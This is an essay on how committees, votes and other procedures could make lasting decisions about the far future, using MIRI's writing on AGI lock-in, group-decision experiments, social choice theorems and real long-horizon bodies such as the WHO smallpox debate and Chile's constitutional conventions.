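# Collective decisions about the far future: committees, votes and their alternatives

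## Who could settle the far future, and by what procedure

Some collective choices, such as how to share out other star systems or which rights a permanent constitution should protect, could have effects lasting thousands or millions of years. Political theorists, economists and moral philosophers have studied how groups make decisions, but mostly over shorter horizons. The long horizon matters more to people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, because AGI might make some choices permanent. There is no agreement on who should make those choices or by what procedure.

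Nate Soares (2022), in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, rejected both design by committee and an immediate popular vote as ways to settle the far future. Soares then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. He was answering the objection that a "pivotal act", a drastic step by which a small group with AGI would end the danger of anyone destroying the world with it, would give too few people too much control over the future. Soares granted that a competent worldwide collaboration would be ideal, but replied that the world does not have one and that design by committee would go badly in practice. He gave an immediate, binding vote by all of humanity on every aspect of the future as an example of a plan that would not realistically work. He also called it morally imperative that no small subset of humanity directly decide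 how the future goes. He proposed ending the emergency first and leaving the question to some later, healthier process.

Soares barely argues for the claims about committees and votes. The only support for the committee claim is one clause appealing to how well committee-driven institutions function today, which names no institution and gives no standard of comparison. The vote claim appears in a parenthesis, without reasons. Both claims may well be true, but they need testing.

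They are also narrower than they look. Soares rules out only an immediate, binding, worldwide vote on everything at once. His remark doesn't cover an advisory vote, a vote on a single question or a vote repeated every twenty years. A committee could also perform badly and still do better than whichever company or government reaches AGI first. One reader in the LessWrong discussion of the essay supported the scepticism by arguing that ending slavery, ending smallpox and landing on the moon did not look much like worldwide collaborations. Smallpox fits this argument poorly, since the World Health Organization ran the eradication campaign.

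Soares puts more work into the case against small groups. He argues that it would have been a tragedy if the Romans had fixed their morals in place 2,000 years ago, and that the same is true of any modern society. A reader objected that a Roman who held those values would have counted it a success. Soares's side replied that Roman values would not have survived the Romans' own reflection, but nobody in the exchange could show this. Soares also wants the group that ends the emergency to hand the larger question to others afterwards, and one critic answered that most groups that seized power with good intentions went on to abuse it. Soares is hopeful because the alignment researchers he knows take egalitarianism and moral humility for granted, and because he thinks competence at the task goes together with willingness to give up control. His first reason rests on his own judgment of his colleagues,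 and neither offers protection if some other group acts first.

By 2025 the emphasis had shifted to halting the development of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). In *Aligned to whom?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares advise world leaders to call such a halt and to leave aside for now what humanity should do with superintelligence. They call that question a trap at present because it makes superintelligence look like a prize. In 2022 Soares had thought a unified global project was unattainable, though he hoped for more modest coordination. Three years later, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's governance team drafted a treaty that would halt development until it can proceed without catastrophic risk.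 MIRI's *Summary* (2026) argues that catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. A halt on these terms postpones the problem of procedure but doesn't remove it, since some body must judge when the condition for lifting the halt is met.

### Decision rules, committees, votes and lock-in

A decision rule, such as majority rule or unanimity, is a procedure that turns the views of several people into one choice. A committee is a small body that deliberates and decides on behalf of a larger group. Authorities must carry out the result of a binding vote but can disregard that of an advisory vote. Committees and popular votes both need a decision rule, and the rule can matter more than the choice between a committee and a vote. For example, a committee split five to four in favor of acting will act under majority rule but not under unanimity.

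In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (2023) define lock-in as the moment when notable uncertainty about how some important feature of the future will turn out in the long run becomes much smaller, because far fewer possibilities still have a non-trivial probability. Lock-in can be unintended. Human extinction counts, and so would a scattering of independent groups into space that made global coordination permanently impossible. They are especially worried about global value lock-in, after which every powerful actor holds values from a much-reduced set and is very unlikely to adopt any from outside it.

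The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier defined lock-in by whether key aspects of a civilisation are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and his co-authors avoid this definition because it leaves unclear who must be unable to make the change. For example, a society's rulers might be able to reform it tomorrow but have been designed never to want to. The probability definition can be applied without deciding whether reform is possible in such a case. Finnveden and his co-authors admit that their definition treats a rash decision to freeze one person's opinions in the same way as a thoughtful society that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind. William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), calls theirs the best definition he knows, and adds that it sets no sharp threshold because "notable" and "significantly" are matters of degree. A group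 can therefore drift into lock-in without making a collective decision to do so.

### How these decisions differ from ordinary ones

Most of the people affected by a decision about the far future do not exist yet. A million years holds about 33,000 generations of thirty years each, and a vote of all humanity today would include only the people now alive. Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill point out in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that people who suffered discrimination won much of the progress against it themselves, through protest, strikes and persuasion. Chickens and people who do not yet exist cannot do this. Digital minds might not do it either, because future engineers could design them never to complain about their servitude.

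Feedback on decisions about the far future comes too late to help. A government that sets a foolish tax can see receipts fall within a year and repeal it, and voters who dislike the result can remove the government. But the people who make a thousand-year decision will normally be dead before anyone can judge it. They also get only one trial, and have no record of similar decisions from which to estimate how often their method goes wrong.

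MacAskill's clearest case of a step that cannot be undone is the settlement of space. He estimates that the sun's total energy output over minutes or hours would be enough to send small craft at close to light speed to every star system in the galaxy, and to other galaxies. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, the first owners could keep them indefinitely, and the method of allocation (first come, first served, or an auction) would permanently fix the distribution of power. Power can also become locked in gradually. Leaders who can secure their position for ten years may use that time to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure forty more, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". Their rule may become irreversible while it still looks temporary, so a procedure reserved for openly permanent decisions could start too late.

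Past attempts to fix the future give reason to doubt that anyone can: Hitler's thousand-year Reich lasted twelve years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that regimes fell through invasion, the death of leaders, new technology and revolt, and that a dominant power with AGI could remove these causes. It could, for instance, have AI systems enforce a constitution after the people who wrote it are gone. Not all of their evidence points to large effects. An analysis by Anders Sandberg, unpublished when they cited it, suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age. They claim only that lasting stability would be feasible, and leave open how likely anyone is to bring it about. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, which a society could achieve by accepting stagnation. They think stability for a trillion years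 is more likely than not to be feasible, setting aside encounters with alien civilisations, and describe their arguments as fairly robust support for a probability of at least 20 per cent. MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the future turns out to be. These estimates are considered guesses rather than measurements, but even a modest chance of a permanent decision makes the procedure worth thinking about in advance.

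### Giving people what they want, or finding the right answer

A group may want a decision rule to aggregate preferences, which means satisfying its members' wishes as far as possible. It may instead want the rule to aggregate judgments, which means pooling what its members believe in order to find the correct answer to a question that has one.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an encyclopedia article about a proposal of Yudkowsky's, contains an example that helps distinguish counting people's wishes from finding out what would do them good. Someone asks for orange juice, not knowing that the juice in the refrigerator is poisonous. The example can be extended to a vote in which four people want orange juice and a fifth, who has read the label, wants lemonade. The four-to-one result accurately records what they want, but it selects the drink that would harm them.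 The size of the majority is no evidence that orange juice is the better choice, because all four votes rest on the same mistaken belief that the juice is safe. A procedure designed to find the right answer would include asking the fifth person why they wanted lemonade.

Compromise also works differently for preferences and for facts. People who want a room at 18 and at 22 degrees may both put up with 20. Arbital's article describes two hypothetical scientists, one who believes that the electron's mass is 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams and one who believes that it is 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴ grams. Both would think a compromise of 9.1 × 10⁻³¹ grams wrong by a factor of a thousand. They can still agree on a method, since both accept that experiment should settle the matter.

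Decisions about the far future raise both factual questions, such as whether settled star systems would be easy to defend, and questions of value, such as whether a galaxy full of blissful but aimless minds would be a good outcome. Philosophers disagree about whether questions of value have correct answers. If they do, a vote can get them wrong, as the four juice drinkers did. If value depends on each person's own attitudes, a group may have no single answer to find, though its members can still be mistaken about facts such as the poison.

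Voters also differ in what they are trying to express. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a woman, Alice, who wants to help the poor and believes that this is best. If she would carry on unchanged after learning that something else was better, she is motivated by that particular cause. If she would switch, she is motivated at least partly by doing what is best, whatever that is. They think that people today are mostly like the first Alice, in that they have things they like and want more of them. This is an impression, not based on a survey. If they are right, voters would mainly express wishes even when the ballot asked for judgments, and two identical votes could mean different things.

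### Five tests for a procedure

Another critic in the LessWrong thread argued that no procedure is neutral, because any way of letting values develop favours some morals over others, and whoever picks it influences the result. This seems right, and it counts against anyone who presents their favourite procedure as simply fair. Procedures still aren't all equal, and five tests show how they differ.

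1. Accuracy. Where a question has a right answer, how likely is the procedure to reach it, and does it draw on what the best-informed members know? People who doubt that there are moral truths can apply this test to factual and logical errors alone.
2. Fairness to minorities and absent people. A simple head count ignores how much each person has at stake. Arbital's article gives the example of a few people who care intensely about preventing cruelty to animals, set against a large majority who would gain very little from it. Absent people do not even enter the count.
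3. Resistance to manipulation. Members may gain by misreporting their views, controlling the agenda, buying votes or making threats, and the larger the stakes, the more such tricks are worth. Rewards outside the meeting count as well. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that any winner-takes-all arrangement for superintelligence would encourage a race to build it.
4. Ability to correct mistakes. This cannot mean that everything stays open to everyone, because a later faction could then use the opening to close it for good. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest an institution that is stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection.
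5. Ability to decide in time. A procedure that would reach an excellent answer in fifty years is useless if events settle the matter in five.

The tests conflict. Unanimity protects every minority present, but it gives each member a veto, which slows decisions and rewards bluffing. A single ruler can decide quickly but would probably fail the other four tests.

People disagree about how much time there would be. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Soares's essay, Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit it, suggested that the gap between AI matching top scientists and far surpassing them might be one year, or perhaps five, and that most hopes for governance seemed to need about fifty. The commenter he was answering replied that fifty years was a bit pessimistic and cited arms control as evidence that governments can move faster. Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons in August 1968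 and states signed the convention in 1972, while New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, took about two years. These treaties show that a few governments can agree on one class of weapon within five years. A settlement of the far future would involve more parties and far more subjects, so those two to four years are better read as a minimum.

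## How committees go wrong, and when they do not

In *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future*, Soares rejected design by committee because of how committees perform today. Psychologists, economists and philosophers have studied that performance and found several ways a committee of sensible people can reach a bad decision. Most of the experiments used small groups, often of students, making minor decisions in a single sitting. Lumen Learning's *Group Decision Making*, an online textbook chapter, adds that laboratory groups usually get more information than real ones, and that people tend to judge a decision by how it turned out. People can judge a decision about the far future only by how the group reached it.

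### Facts that only one member knows

Suppose three people must decide whether a suspect is guilty. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows one exonerating fact that the others don't. Each person sees two facts against the suspect and one in favour, so a vote without discussion would be unanimous for guilt. If they share what they know, they find three facts in the suspect's favour and two against. This example from *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* is a good argument for having committees meet, because discussion can lead a group to an answer that it would miss by counting separate votes, even if it gave confident voters more weight.

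Psychologists call this arrangement of facts a hidden profile. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tested whether real groups uncover one. They gave 228 students descriptions of three invented candidates for student president, and put the students in groups of four to choose the best. Candidate A had eight good points, four neutral and four bad, while B and C each had four good, eight neutral and four bad. In 18 groups every member read everything, and 83 per cent of these groups chose A. In the rest, each student read all four of A's bad points but only two of the good ones. Each member got a different two, so the group as a whole still had all eight. Of the 38 such groups that reached a decision, only 7 (18 per cent) chose A.

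Discussion tended to make things worse. Where the descriptions favoured B, 61 per cent of students preferred B before the discussion and 75 per cent afterwards. Students in the groups with divided information remembered more of the winner's good points after discussion, most of which they had already known, but not significantly more of its bad ones. The seven groups that chose A had all, by chance, started with at least two members who favoured it. Stasser and Titus had even warned everyone that other members might have different information. They use "best" only to mean the option that most of the group's combined information supports.

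Part of the explanation is probability. If each of four members has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four will come up 76 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for a fact known to only one. People also tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer, partly because they expect to argue for a side.

In 2012, Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 later studies of this kind in a meta-analysis. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, they found that groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information. If this is a ratio of odds, as is common in meta-analyses, a group with an 80 per cent chance of success under full information would have about a 33 per cent chance with a hidden profile. Adding members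 doesn't reliably help. Larger groups typically talk for longer and spend more of that time on what everyone knows, without necessarily bringing out more of what only one person knows.

Expertise and good intentions are not enough to solve the problem. In *Diagnosing groups* (Larson, Christensen and colleagues, 1998), three-person teams of physicians diagnosing two hypothetical cases also brought up shared information earlier and more often than unshared information. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, group members had identical goals and earned money for good choices, so nobody had a motive to withhold information, but the groups still chose the inferior option most of the time.

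Groups do seem to choose better when their members disagree at the start. Stasser and Titus had expected groups split between B and C to do better than groups united behind B, but found no sign of it. *Group decision making in hidden profile situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) reports a larger test, in which 135 three-person groups chose among four job applicants. Groups that initially agreed on a wrong applicant hardly ever found the right one. Groups that initially disagreed found the right one significantly more often, even when every member started out wrong, mainly because they discussed the case more intensely. Soares took comfort in how much alignment researchers agree on. Shared values may make a group easier to trust, but if its members also agree from the start on which plan is best, these experiments suggest that they would rarely discover that they were wrong.

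### Consistent members, inconsistent group

A committee can have all the relevant facts and still contradict itself. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) begins with a case from the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Under the law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

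| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge answers consistently, but the majority's answers contradict one another. The defendant wins by two to one if the court votes only on liability, but loses if it votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from them. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. A body deciding whether to lift a halt on AI development could face it too, if it had to find both that the methods were safe and that the developers were trustworthy.

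In another example, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree that this would be worth doing only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different one of these premises, so all three oppose the purchase, yet each premise passes by two votes to one. Reasoning from the premises would therefore commit the group to buying the device.

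The votes can be held months apart. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, then has to decide in September whether to cut other spending. The earlier votes may imply an answer that the majority in September rejects. A settlement of the far future would probably consist of many such decisions, made over decades by a changing membership, so contradictions could easily accumulate.

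List and Pettit prove that the problem extends beyond majority rule. They require a procedure to work for any combination of consistent individual views, treat all members alike and handle every proposition in the same way. The resulting group view must be complete (it accepts each proposition or its negation), consistent and deductively closed (it includes whatever follows from the propositions it accepts). No procedure can meet all these conditions when the propositions are connected as the judges' questions are.

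A group can avoid inconsistency by dropping one of the conditions. It can vote only on the premises, which treats some propositions differently from others, or let one judge decide, which treats members unequally. It could also accept a proposition only if more than two thirds of its members do. On the judges' questions, any three accepted propositions would then share at least one supporter, and since that person's views are consistent, the group's would be too. But the group would have no view on questions where neither side passed the threshold.

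List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, showed that the dilemma also disappears if an odd number of members can stand in a row so that, on every question, those who say yes are all to one side of those who say no. The majority then always agrees with the member in the middle, who is consistent, so the majority is too. The three judges can't form such a row. Putting Judge 3 in the middle works for both premises, but on liability Judge 3 says yes while the judges on either side say no.

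### When everyone has a veto

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) argued in *Convicting the Innocent* that a jury required to be unanimous may convict more innocent people than it would under other rules. Condorcet's jury theorem, the classic argument for pooling votes, assumes that people vote according to their own information, but Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed that unanimity gives jurors a reason not to. Their result matters for irreversible steps, where unanimity looks like the safest rule because a single doubter can stop the step.

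In one example, six jurors each see a private clue that is right 70 per cent of the time. Guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, and the jurors want to convict whenever guilt is more likely than not. If everyone voted according to their clue, the jury would convict an innocent defendant less than once in a thousand trials, because all six clues would have to be wrong.

Now consider a juror whose clue points to innocence. Her vote changes the verdict only if the other five all vote to convict. If they are voting honestly, that means there are five clues for guilt against her one for innocence, so she should vote to convict as well. But if every juror reasoned like this, the votes would contain no information and she would have no reason to trust them. In the model's equilibrium, jurors with an innocent clue vote to convict with some probability *s*, chosen so that neither vote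 is better for them:

0.3 × (0.7 + 0.3*s*)⁵ = 0.7 × (0.3 + 0.7*s*)⁵

The brackets give the chance that another juror votes to convict a guilty defendant (on the left) and an innocent one (on the right). The solution is *s* ≈ 0.65. Working out the error rates for this example gives:

| Rule | Convicts an innocent defendant | Acquits a guilty one |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, three jurors | 14% | 50% |
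| Unanimity, six jurors | 19% | 48% |
| Four votes out of six | 7% | 26% |

Under the four-vote rule, jurors have no reason to vote against their clues, and the jury makes fewer errors of both kinds. Under unanimity, the share of innocent defendants convicted rises as the jury grows, approaching 23 per cent with these numbers.

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested this in the laboratory with groups of three and six. Under unanimity, many people voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. But contrary to the theory, the groups made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule. A few people voting according to their own information could explain much of this. If one of the six jurors in the example votes according to her clue while the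 others follow the equilibrium, the rate of wrongful convictions falls from 19 to about 7 per cent.

The basic model also leaves out discussion and mistrials. Coughlan (2000) points out in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* that jurors talk before they vote, and that a divided jury normally produces a mistrial, not an acquittal. Jurors who share an aim can tell each other what they saw. If acquittal must also be unanimous, a juror's vote matters whether the other five want to acquit or convict, so she can no longer assume that their clues point to guilt. The working version, *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997), gives conditions under which jurors vote honestly and unanimity makes fewer errors than any other rule. The case against unanimity as a way of finding the truth is therefore weaker than the basic model suggests, at least for committees whose members share an aim and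 talk openly. Members of a committee on the far future may well have different aims, and then they can also use their vetoes to bargain.

### Packages that few members would have chosen whole

Suppose three countries negotiate a charter worth 10 points to each of them, and each can veto it. Each threatens to use its veto unless the charter includes an extra clause it wants. A clause is worth 4 points to the country demanding it and takes 3 points from each of the others. With all three clauses in, every country gets 10 + 4 − 6 = 8 points. All three accept, because 8 is better than nothing, though all would have preferred the charter without the extra clauses. A majority would strike out any one of the clauses, but the country that wants it can block the change. Some of the threats may be bluffs, but a country that calls one risks losing the whole charter.

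Majority rule has a similar problem when members trade votes. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each sponsor two projects. Each project gives its sponsor 3 points and takes 2 from each of the other two people, so without trading it would lose by two votes to one. Ana and Ben agree to support one of each other's projects, so they each gain 1 point and Carla loses 4. Ben and Carla then make the same deal, and so do Carla and Ana. All six projects pass, and each person has gained 2 points from their own deals and lost 4 from the deal between the other two, leaving everyone 2 points worse off than if nothing had passed. But refusing to trade doesn't help any of them, because each deal benefits the two people who make it whatever the third person does. William Riker and Steven Brams described this problem in *The Paradox of Vote Trading* (1973).

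Vote-trading can also help. If each project brought its sponsor 5 points, the same three deals would leave everyone 2 points better off, and people who cared strongly about one issue could get their way on it. The trades in this example turn out well or badly depending on how much people outside each deal lose. People who haven't been born have no votes to trade, so they are outside every deal.

### Three committees with long horizons

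The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico holds waste from the American nuclear weapons programme in a bed of salt about 650 metres underground. Federal rules cover the next 10,000 years and require markers to warn people against digging there. Sandia National Laboratories first asked sixteen outside experts, in four teams, how future societies might disturb the site. In 1991 and 1992 it asked thirteen more, including specialists in linguistics, anthropology and astronomy, to work on the markers in two separate teams. Kathleen Trauth, Stephen Hora and Robert Guzowski published the results in 1993 in *Expert Judgment on Markers to Deter Inadvertent Human Intrusion into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant*.

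One team emphasized menacing landscapes, such as a field of giant stone thorns, which might frighten people who couldn't read any of the inscriptions. The other relied more on symbols and written messages. The split into two teams was useful because it showed how much the answer depended on who was on the panel, which a single panel of thirteen might have missed. The Department of Energy later planned a large earth bank and granite monuments with inscriptions in seven languages, but it doesn't have to put up the permanent markers until the plant closes. These panels had an easier task than most committees on the far future would have, because they were advisory, no member had a veto and everyone wanted to keep people away from the waste. They show that a committee can bring together expertise that no single person has, though nobody can check for centuries whether the warnings will work.

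The World Health Assembly, where the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) meet, has been considering whether to destroy the last stocks of smallpox virus for about thirty years. The assembly declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, and two laboratories, one in Atlanta and one in Siberia, keep the only authorised stocks. WHO's expert advisers had recommended destroying them by the end of 1993, and later by June 1995. In 1996 the assembly set a date of 30 June 1999. As that date approached, it allowed the laboratories to keep the virus until 2002 at the latest, and in 2002 it extended the permission without setting an end date. It discussed the question again in 2011, 2014 and 2019. As of 2025 it had set no new date for destruction, and both laboratories still held the virus.

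There was a good case for waiting, because governments can destroy the stocks in any later year but can't easily undo the destruction. Researchers also used the time to test two smallpox drugs, in part with live virus, and American regulators approved them in 2018 and 2021. But keeping the virus has risks. In 1978, a year after the last natural case, smallpox from a university laboratory in Birmingham, England, killed Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked in the same building.

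Waiting also changed what destruction would achieve. In 2014 staff at the US National Institutes of Health found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom, and in 2018 a Canadian team published an account of building horsepox, a related virus, from mail-order DNA fragments. Destroying the two official stocks would now do less to rid the world of smallpox than seemed likely in 1993. The delay from 1999 to 2002 looks like a decision, because it had a research programme and a deadline attached. The open-ended delay since then is harder to distinguish from a failure to agree. The assembly doesn't hold the virus, so it would have depended on the United States and Russia to carry out even a clear vote.

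Chile's experience is less encouraging. In October 2020, after a year of mass protest, 78 per cent of voters chose to replace the constitution of 1980, which dated from the Pinochet dictatorship. In May 2021 they elected a convention of 155 members, with almost equal numbers of men and women and 17 seats for indigenous peoples. Every article needed a two-thirds majority, a rule meant to force broad agreement. But the main right-wing list won only 37 seats, well short of the third needed to block an article. The convention wrote 388 articles, which voters had to accept or reject as a whole. On 4 September 2022, 62 per cent voted against. Turnout was little more than 40 per cent in the convention election but about 86 per cent in this vote, because voting was now compulsory.

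The politicians who organised a second attempt tried to learn from this. A commission of 24 experts appointed by Congress wrote a first draft, and an elected council of only 51 members revised it. Changes needed a three-fifths majority. This time right-wing parties won 34 seats, enough to pass changes on their own, and they moved the draft well to the right. On 17 December 2023 voters rejected that version too, by 56 per cent to 44, and the amended constitution of 1980 stayed in force.

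In both rounds a supermajority rule failed to produce compromise because the losing side had won too few seats to block proposals. A two-thirds threshold protects a minority only if it holds more than a third of the seats. Voters rejected both drafts in the final referendums, so a binding public vote can catch a committee's mistakes. But they had to accept or reject each draft as a whole, so they couldn't keep the articles they liked.

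### What better design can repair

Whether a group solves a hidden profile depends at least partly on how its meeting is run. A chair can collect everyone's facts in writing before anyone states a preference, assign members responsibility for particular subjects, and choose members who disagree at the outset. *How to achieve synergy in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch, 2012) reviews more than 25 years of this research and concludes that groups should make both their discussion and their members' processing of information more intense and less biased. Changing how members process information is the hardest part, because people who have already picked an option tend to play down facts that count against it, even after the group has heard them. A chair also cannot draw out facts that no member knows.

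A committee can avoid contradicting itself by settling whether it will vote on premises or on conclusions. It needs to do this before anyone knows how members will vote, since whoever chooses afterwards can pick the result. Voting on each clause separately would break up bad packages, but it brings back the discursive dilemma, because clauses in a constitution depend on each other. A committee might vote for a generous set of rights and against the taxes to pay for them. Nobody has found a way to avoid both bad packages and contradictions in every case, and List and Pettit's theorem gives reason to doubt that anyone will.

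Better procedure helps much less when members' aims conflict. If members want the same thing, honest discussion removes most of the objections to requiring unanimity, but a member who gains from a bad clause has no reason to be honest about it. Procedure also can't make a committee representative if the wrong people are on it, as happened twice in Chile.

The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Soares's. A committee is likely to do badly if it has to settle the whole future in one document and its members hold vetoes and want different things. But a committee with a single question, a shared aim, some initial disagreement and enough time can do better than its members would alone. Soares's alternative also has less of an advantage over committees than it seems to, because the small group he expects to end the emergency would be a committee too. Its members would have to pool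 what they know and agree on a plan, probably in a hurry and in secret, and most would have started out agreeing with each other.

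## What a vote of all humanity could and could not express

Soares also dismissed an immediate, binding vote by everyone alive. Logistics alone don't rule it out. About 642 million people voted in India's 2024 general election, which took six weeks, and a worldwide vote would have to reach roughly nine times as many adults. Interpreting the result would be harder. A majority vote is a fair way to choose between two options and can be a good guide to the truth, but it becomes a worse guide when voters share the same mistakes, and with three or more options there may be no majority.

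### Equal votes and the odds of being right

The simplest argument for a worldwide vote is that it gives everyone the same standing, so a farmer in Malawi would count for as much as the head of an AI company. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib defend markets and democracy as the best way to govern even the far future, partly because democratic institutions help people with different reasonable values to compromise. They also warn that easily copied AI voters could break the system. The mathematician Kenneth May gave a formal argument for majority rule in 1952, proving that with two options it is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds to changes of mind, so that one extra supporter breaks a tie.

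A crowd can also be right more often than its members. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the original jury theorem in 1785. It applies to a choice between two options, one of which is correct. If every voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and voters' errors are independent, then the majority's chance of being right rises towards certainty as more people vote.

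If 10,001 voters are each right 51 per cent of the time, on average about 5,101 of them will vote correctly, 100 more than a majority needs. Chance typically moves the count by about 50 votes (the standard deviation). The majority is wrong only when the count falls at least two standard deviations below average, so it is right about 98 per cent of the time. If each voter is right 49 per cent of the time, the majority is right only about 2 per cent of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further.

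Now suppose the voters all rely on the same evidence. Six times in ten the evidence is sound, and each voter is right 55 per cent of the time. The other four times it is misleading, and each is right only 45 per cent of the time. A single voter is right 51 per cent of the time overall, but the majority in a large electorate will almost always follow the evidence, whether it is sound or misleading.

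| Number of voters | Independent, each right 51% | Independent, each right 49% | Shared evidence, each right 51% overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 49% | 51% |
| 101 | 58% | 42% | 57% |
| 10,001 | 98% | 2% | 60% |
| 1,000,001 | almost 100% | almost 0% | 60% |

A secret ballot stops people from copying each other's votes, but they may still have read the same reports or learned the same concepts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, such common causes are abundant and usually make voters' errors coincide, so it is untenable to claim that a huge electorate is infallible. The more modest claim that larger groups are more reliable than smaller ones holds under more realistic assumptions. For decisions about the far future, the common causes would include growing up within the same hundred years, and a vote of all eight billion people wouldn't reveal a moral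 blind spot that almost all of them share.

The modest claim also depends on new voters being about as good as the old ones. If three experts are each right 80 per cent of the time, their majority will be right 90 per cent of the time. If two people who are guessing join them, that falls to 82 per cent. Leaving the decision to the experts would avoid this drop, but someone would have to identify them. The philosopher David Estlund objects that nobody can establish beyond reasonable doubt who is competent, so those left out could fairly complain about being ruled by the rest. His objection is especially strong for thousand-year decisions, because nobody has a record of making them successfully.

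### Three options and no winner

Condorcet himself found that his method could lead to contradictions with three or more options, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Condorcet jury theorem* recounts. Suppose humanity must choose between settling other star systems now (Settle), leaving the decision for a thousand years (Wait) and keeping them as a permanent wilderness (Reserve). Three equally large groups rank the options as follows:

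| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Settle | Wait | Reserve |
| Group 2 | Wait | Reserve | Settle |
| Group 3 | Reserve | Settle | Wait |

None of these rankings is foolish. Group 2 wants more time to think and, failing that, would rather leave the stars alone than rush. Group 3 wants a wilderness, but if people are going to settle the stars anyway, it trusts the present generation more than unknown later ones. Yet Settle beats Wait, Wait beats Reserve, and Reserve beats Settle, each by two groups to one. This is a majority cycle, in which two thirds of humanity would prefer the same alternative to whichever option wins.

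If each voter were equally likely to hold any possible ranking, the chance of a cycle in a large electorate would be about 9 per cent with three options and about 25 per cent with five. Real opinions aren't random, and researchers have found few clear cycles in real elections. Some political theorists hope that discussion makes cycles rarer by helping people agree on what the choice is about. Ingham (2013) finds neither a good theoretical reason nor solid evidence for this, but he argues that the paradoxes are less troubling for direct democracy than for systems that give ordinary citizens a limited role.

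Majority voting can't produce a cycle if the options lie along a single line and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the median voter's favourite then beats every alternative. A vote on how many years to wait before launching the first ships might meet this condition, but a vote that also covered who owns what and which rights should apply at the destination probably wouldn't.

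### What Arrow proved, and why honest voting can backfire

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty goes well beyond majority rule. He considered every procedure that turns individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. A ranking must be transitive, which means that if Settle is above Wait and Wait is above Reserve, Settle must be above Reserve. Arrow set four conditions for such a procedure.

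- The procedure works for any rankings that voters may have (unrestricted domain).
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranks it higher (the Pareto principle).
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how voters rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- No single voter's preferences always prevail over everyone else's (no dictatorship).

No procedure can meet all four. To see why, take the three groups above and suppose that Groups 1 and 2 together can get their way whenever they agree. They agree that Wait is better than Reserve, so the group ranking puts Wait above Reserve. If it also puts Settle above Reserve, Group 1 has got its way alone, because nobody else prefers Settle to Reserve. If it doesn't, it must put Wait above Settle, and Group 2 has got its way alone, because nobody else prefers Wait to Settle.

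Independence means that this victory can't depend on where people rank the third option, and a further step extends the victory to every pair of options. So any group that always gets its way contains a smaller group that always gets its way. The Pareto principle gives this power to the whole electorate, and repeating the argument shrinks the powerful group until it has one member, a dictator.

Every voting system therefore fails at least one condition. Majority rule may fail to produce a ranking. The Borda count, which gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third, always produces a ranking but violates independence. Suppose three people rank the options Settle, Wait, Reserve and two rank them Wait, Reserve, Settle. Wait wins with 7 points to Settle's 6. If Reserve, which nobody ranked first, is removed from the ballot, Settle wins by three votes to two.

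Arrow's theorem assumes that people report their true rankings, but they may have reasons not to. Suppose the three groups vote on Settle against Wait, and then on the winner against Reserve. If everyone votes honestly, Settle wins the first round and Reserve the second, which is the worst result for Group 1. If Group 1 pretends to prefer Wait in the first round, Wait wins both rounds and Group 1 gets its second choice. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved separately, in 1973 and 1975, that if a rule always picks a single winner, works for any rankings and allows at least three options to win, then either one voter is a dictator or somebody can sometimes gain by voting dishonestly.

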